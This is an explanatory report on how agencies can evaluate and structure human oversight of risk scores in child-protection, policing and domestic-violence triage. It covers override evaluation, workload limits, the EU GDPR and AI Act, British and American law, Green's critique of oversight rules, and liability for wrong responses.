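To judge the overrides, each agency uses hospital records to count how many of the 50 children came to serious harm within a year. It then estimates how many would have come to harm if the visits had gone ahead. The table assumes that a visit would have halved each child's risk, and that the agencies used the 50 visits for other families, where each visit lowered the risk by 4 percentage points.

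| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed after a cancelled visit | 1 | 6 |
| Expected number if the visits had gone ahead | 0.5 | 3 |
| Extra children harmed because of the overrides | 0.5 | 3 |
| Children protected by visits elsewhere | 2 | 2 |
| Net effect of the overrides | 1.5 fewer harmed | 1 more harmed |

Supervisors' overrides led to better results than the default in agency A and worse results in agency B. Agency A's overrides were good overall, even though one child came to harm after a cancelled visit and that case would probably reach the newspapers.

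The number in the second row is the hardest to estimate. The rate of harm among the 950 children the agency did visit may be a poor guide, because supervisors cancel visits when they think a case is different, for example because the child has moved in with his grandmother. If they are right, the 50 children whose visits were cancelled would have been safer than the 950 anyway, and the comparison would make the overrides look better than they were.

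Randomization would give a better estimate. The agency could cancel a random half of the visits that supervisors ask to cancel and carry out the rest. The extra visits take staff time and can be hard on families, but they do not leave a child without protection. The agency should not randomize requests to add a visit, because half of the children supervisors are worried about would go without one.

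Small numbers are another problem. If overrides were equally good in both agencies, a gap as large as one harmed child against six would still arise by chance about 11% of the time. An agency would need to combine several years of overrides, or measure a more common outcome, before praising or blaming anyone.

The agency also needs to look for overrides that should have happened. Suppose experienced staff do a blind reassessment of a random 100 of the 950 visited cases and would have cancelled four of the visits. Supervisors then probably missed about 38 chances to override across all 950 cases. The reviewers could be wrong too, so the agency should treat that figure as a measure of disagreement until it has outcomes to compare.

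Evaluators should repeat these calculations for each racial group with enough cases, because overrides can help children on average while subjecting families in one group to needless investigations.

### Design choices for review

Officials could record their own judgement before seeing the score. The agency could then use the formula above to calculate the score's influence on each decision and check whether that influence was larger for some groups. Similarly, Colorado's teams heard the allegation before the supervisor opened the tool. But writing down a judgement may make an official reluctant to change it, which could increase selective adherence. An agency should therefore compare outcomes with and without this step before requiring it.

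There is better evidence for making sure workers have information that the software lacks. The meta-analysis found that people and software worked best together when the people were better at the task, and having information the software lacks can make them better. *Better Together?* says such information may have been crucial in Colorado. Staff who do not know what the score already includes may count a parent's old conviction twice. An agency can help staff learn more by giving them more time to talk to the caller. Removing useful data from the software just to give people something to add would be a mistake.

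*Deciding in teams* has only weak support, from the comparison of team sizes in Colorado, and it takes a lot of staff time. If each decision took ten minutes, a county with 80 decisions a day would need about 67 staff hours for teams of five, compared with 27 for pairs. The county could reserve teams for reports where the first person is unsure.

Many agencies require written reasons only from staff who override. This makes following the score easier as well as safer. Requiring reasons for accepted scores too would remove that advantage, but after a few hundred cases staff might just type "agree with score". A compromise is to ask for reasons for every override and for a random sample of accepted scores. In the example, sampling 50 of the 950 accepted scores would give the agency as many reasons for following the score as for overriding it. There seems to be no trial of this in police or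 social-service triage.

Allowing overrides in both directions lets staff correct scores that are too high or too low. In the example, a rule like VioGén's, which allows changes only towards more protection, would have helped agency B and hurt agency A. An agency could begin by requiring a second person to approve each downward override, and drop the requirement if the results are good. The opposite risk appeared in Kentucky, where judges could depart from the tool in either direction and mostly ignored its advice to release.

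None of this works if staff have no time to think. An agency could base a workload limit on how long a proper review takes. If each review takes 20 minutes, one person can do about 21 in a seven-hour day, so if she is given 80, most will get only a glance. The agency could check the limit by inserting test cases with deliberately wrong scores and recording how many she catches at different workloads. It would have to remove the test cases before anyone acted on them. Such tests matter most when the software is reliable. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, so a tool that rarely fails may get the least scrutiny.

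### Sending people only some of the cases

If a workload limit prevents people from reviewing every case, the agency must decide which ones they should review. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Maithra Raghu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from making the software more accurate. They propose estimating how likely the algorithm and a person each are to be wrong on each case, then assigning human effort where it reduces errors most. In a related approach that computer scientists call "learning to defer", a model learns both to make predictions and to recognise which cases it should pass to a person.

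Let a be the algorithm's chance of error in a case, h the person's chance of error and k the cost of a review, measured in errors. The system should pass the case on if

a − h > k

If an agency has 1,000 reports and staff time for only 200, the 200 where the software is least certain may not be the best ones for staff to review, because people may be uncertain about those cases too.

| Type of report | Number | Software's error rate | Staff's error rate |
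|---|---|---|---|
| Long, consistent family history | 600 | 5% | 15% |
| No family history | 200 | 30% | 15% |
| Contradictory accounts | 200 | 35% | 33% |

The software alone would make 160 errors. Sending staff the contradictory reports, where the software does worst, reduces this only to 156. Sending them the families with no history instead reduces it to 130, because staff learn much more from the call than the software gets from the database. Staff would make 186 errors if they had time to handle all 1,000 cases.

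There is little direct evidence that dividing a task between people and AI in advance improves results. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this. In those three, people and AI together did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and generative AI divided the work (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

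Police and welfare agencies would also find the error rates hard to estimate. They often do not know what happened in cases they closed, and staff who see only difficult cases may do worse and might lose their sense of what an ordinary family looks like. An agency could reduce both problems by giving reviewers a random sample of the cases the software would otherwise handle alone. In the example, staff could use 20 of their 200 reviews for this. The sample would also help the agency notice when the software's 5% error rate starts to rise.

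## Legal duties to keep a human decision

If an agency sends its staff only 200 of 1,000 reports, software alone decides the other 800. A European agency would usually need specific legal authority to do that, because data-protection law restricts significant decisions made without a human. The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. It bans some predictions of crime and requires suppliers to design other systems so that people can oversee them.

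### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A child-protection hotline has no contract with the families reported to it and can hardly ask for their consent, so it would need a law authorising it to make such decisions about them.

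A default is hard to classify under this rule. Suppose the software closes the report about the boy with the bruise unless a supervisor steps in, and she never opens it. She had the power to intervene, but no human considered his case. Approving the closure with a quick click would not help the agency much either. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

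The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). In that case, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked for the data behind the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

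The judges wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could then point to the employee who signed the refusal as the human decision-maker, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would not have to explain it.

Triage often has the same two steps. If a state office calculates hotline scores and county staff close nearly every report that scores below 5, the state's calculation might count as the decision, even though a supervisor signs each closure. But the Court did not say how heavily staff must rely on a score for this to apply, and its case concerned a private contract and a separate company. Allegheny's staff followed the high-risk default 61% of the time, well short of "almost every time". A European agency whose staff followed a similar default in 98% of cases would have much more reason to worry that its scores count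 as decisions.

Police data comes under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state writes into its own legislation. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. Police cannot rely on consent or a contract instead. The wording is close to Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Court of Justice interpreted only the GDPR in SCHUFA, so national courts might not treat police scores the same way.

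### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits (quoted from *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

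The ban is based on the presumption of innocence. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says authorities should judge people on what they have done, not solely on characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, debt or type of car.

Suppose a camera films a man leaving a burgled house. Software that helps a detective compare his movements with other burglaries would probably fall within the exception, but software that had picked him out the week before because of his debts and address would not.

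A list like Chicago's is a harder case. The law firm Freshfields reports that, in the Commission's view, the ban can cover risk scores based on police records if its other conditions are met. Review at headquarters would not by itself make such a list legal, because the exception requires facts about a crime before the software is used. A supplier could still argue that arrests are facts about conduct, so the score does not rely "solely" on a profile. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as limited in scope, and the word "solely" is a large part of the reason.

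### Which triage tools count as high-risk

The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, in Annex III, that it allows under conditions. These uses include some systems for policing, public assistance and emergency calls. The table shows how both parts of the Act apply to three kinds of tool.

| Tool | Does the ban apply? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of crime on a city block | No, unless police use it to score the people who live there | Probably not |
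| Risk score for a victim of domestic violence | Probably not, if police use it after she reports an offence | Yes, if it is an AI system |
| Child-protection hotline score | Probably not, if staff use it to assess a specific report | Unclear |

The policing entries on the list concern people rather than places, so a map like Philadelphia's seems to fall outside them. Another entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, could apply to software that sends out patrols. It covers systems that classify emergency calls or are used "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency responders. That clearly includes software that grades a 999-style call about shouting upstairs, but it hardly describes software that sends a car to patrol a forecast square between calls. A gunshot detector is closer because police treat its alerts as emergencies, even though nobody has made a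 call.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems explicitly includes victim-risk scores, and the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives domestic-violence risk assessment as an example. *High risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile individuals.

It is less certain whether VioGén is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. VioGén is more likely to qualify if its developers estimated its unpublished weights from past cases than if experts chose them. Sanz Gallardo assumes that it qualifies. Excluding it because its arithmetic is simple would be odd, since the consequences for a woman assigned a low risk level are the same either way.

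For child protection, the most relevant entry concerns eligibility for what the European Commission's *Essential Services* calls "essential public assistance benefits and services". A hotline score is not obviously about eligibility, because families do not apply for investigations and may dread them. The Commission gives the example of a health tool that finds people who need preventive care without judging their eligibility. That tool falls outside the entry, but only if nobody uses its output for prioritising, and prioritising is the whole purpose of a hotline score. A score like Hello Baby's is more closely connected to eligibility because it determines how much support a family gets.

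If the police used the same child-protection score to estimate who might become a victim of crime, it would be high-risk under the policing entry. The duties could therefore depend on which agency uses the score. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which might settle such questions, were still a draft in May 2026.

### What the AI Act means by human oversight

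Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any case. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

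VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, which may not satisfy Article 14. Spain could argue that the rule is proportionate because it errs towards protection. An officer who has to send a patrol she thinks unnecessary could object that she cannot reverse the output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what overseers are able to do, not how well they do it. A supplier could meet the requirement by providing a clear explanation, a training course and an override button, even if officials then caught hardly any errors. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and to describe their oversight measures, but it does not require them to test whether those measures work.

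*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gave agencies more time by moving the start of the Act's high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. A police force that introduces a victim-risk score in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply. The GDPR, the police directive and the ban apply in the meantime.

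The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. More usefully, the European Union now lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The law mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. An agency could use this power to check whether its staff override scores more often for one ethnic group, but it is not required to do so.

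### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers can add detail in regulations.

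Suppose Untrite's software rates a call "low" and the call handler accepts the rating within a second. A court deciding whether this was a human decision would probably ask whether she had the time, information and authority to choose another response. Neither her presence nor how often handlers override the software would be enough to show that she did.

A decision may still be lawful without meaningful human involvement. The Act allows most significant automated decisions, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data, as long as the agency tells the person and lets them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police follow parallel rules but can withhold these safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect would obstruct an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, which could be hours too late to change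 the response to an emergency call.

It is also unclear when a triage step counts as a significant decision. A caller who reports noise to the 101 line and accepts a transfer to the council has lost a few minutes if the noise came from a party. But if it came from a man beating his girlfriend upstairs, the transfer was very significant for her, although she never spoke to anyone.

### American rules

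The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but some states and cities regulate particular tools. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. New York City requires its agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, which lets the public find out about its child-protection models. These rules mostly determine whether an agency may have a tool and what it must disclose, and give officials little guidance on what to do with a particular score.

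Courts have relied more directly on human discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from the COMPAS risk-assessment software at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that only accompanies decisions a judge would have made anyway cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

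### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks most oversight rules wrongly assume that an official can make a doubtful tool safe, the same fault he sees in *Loomis*. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. Under those seven, officials should generally understand how the software works, consider all other relevant factors and be free to disagree with it.

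He argues that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. People who are free to disagree with a recommendation often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists after training. In London, police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. The task may be unreasonable, because agencies tend to buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to catch its mistakes.

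Requiring oversight that does not work can do harm by making a poor tool look acceptable. Allegheny County, for example, said its tool had few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green replies that an agency that would not trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it.

Oversight rules can also shift blame to the person with the least control over the system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective because they had put such a system into use.

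#### Does the field evidence support him?

Results from real agencies are more encouraging than Green suggests. He mentions only in passing that Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores. The later Colorado trial found less harm among children when teams could see a score. So blanket claims that officials cannot use algorithms well are wrong, at least for child protection.

But the Colorado teams made their own decision, with the score as one fact among several, and do not seem to have helped mainly by catching the software's errors. Green's criticism applies much better to an official who sees a finished recommendation and has to say whether it is wrong. Lawmakers use "human oversight" for both arrangements, although only the first has good trial evidence behind it in this field.

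He also objects that perfect oversight would correct a tool's mistakes without making its purpose legitimate, and no such trial can settle that objection. A parent who thinks the county should send money instead of investigators would still think so even if the investigators visited the right homes.

### Testing before use

Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. He would prohibit some uses, including predictive policing, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far independent tests show the software can be trusted.

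| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy software** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

A speeding camera belongs at the bottom left. A hotline score belongs on the right, and its row depends on how well the score performs locally.

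The agency would then have to show that staff make better decisions with the software. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on lay people, then testing practitioners, and monitoring what happens after adoption, including racial disparities in overrides. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the tool went into use. Cambridge's council procedure is one of Green's models.

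The burden of proof seems rightly placed, but the order of the tests is questionable for triage. Lay volunteers may do badly with a score that helps a trained team, so an agency that stopped after testing with volunteers could reject a useful tool. It could instead run the software for a few months without showing staff the scores, to check its predictions, and then show the scores for a random half of households, as in Colorado. That would expose real families to an unproven tool, so the agency would need a rule for stopping early if things went wrong.

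Small agencies could not run a trial alone. Even the Colorado trial left much doubt about its results. Several counties could share a trial, or a state could refuse to fund a tool until someone had tested it in one. Public approval would not replace evidence from a trial, since a council can vote for a popular tool that does not work.

#### Who would hear a complaint?

A possible argument for keeping human reviewers, even if they never improve a decision, is that people need someone to argue with. Green does not want to abolish them, and he cites the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that treating people as individuals requires human judgement. But a right to human review after a decision is useful only if the person harmed knows about the decision and has the means to challenge it.

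The person affected by a triage decision is often the last to learn of it. A boy whose teacher reported his bruise cannot appeal against the closure of a report he has never heard of. His teacher could appeal for him if the agency told her that it had closed the report and gave her a number to call. A woman whom VioGén rates as low risk is better placed, because Spanish police now have to explain the rating to her. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision that seriously affects them on a high-risk system.

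The person who hears the complaint does not have to be the one who accepted the score, and probably should not be. That person needs the authority to change the response and enough time to do it. An agency could automate more of its routine decisions and still provide this kind of review, as the Dutch student-grant office did for students who objected.

### Who answers for a wrong response

In the EU, the agency has most of the legal responsibility towards the person affected. It is normally the "controller" of the data, so it has to justify its use of a score and may owe compensation if that use was unlawful. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an outside body that calculates a decisive score may also be responsible for it under the GDPR.

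Compensation for a bad outcome depends largely on national law. Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her after VioGén had rated her risk as negligible, and her family won its case against the Spanish state. Compensation is harder to obtain under British law. In 2009 Joanna Michael rang 999 and said that her former boyfriend had threatened to kill her. The call reached a neighbouring police force, and was given a lower priority when that force passed it to her own. He killed her before officers arrived. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence, but it allowed her family to pursue a human-rights claim.

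In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court similarly held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence. The county's social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but they left the boy at home, where the father caused him permanent brain damage. Because of this rule, it can be easier to sue over an intrusive response, as Alek Schott did after his traffic stop, than over a visit that never happened. An agency that set its thresholds only to avoid lawsuits would therefore miss more children in danger.

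Suppliers have mostly been able to rely on their contracts, and on the fact that a human made the final decision, to avoid liability. A new EU product-liability directive will make it easier to claim against them for injuries caused by defective software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A woman whose former partner attacked her after the software wrongly gave her case a low score would still have to show that the software was defective and that a correct score would have prevented the attack. An agency can better protect itself in advance by writing performance limits into the contract.

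Front-line staff should answer for what they could reasonably have done. Green would not give them complete immunity, but he would consider whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could have overseen it properly. An officer who ignores a breached restraining order because the screen shows "low" has made her own mistake. If her agency gives her far more cases than she has time to read, the manager who set the workload is more to blame for the errors she misses.
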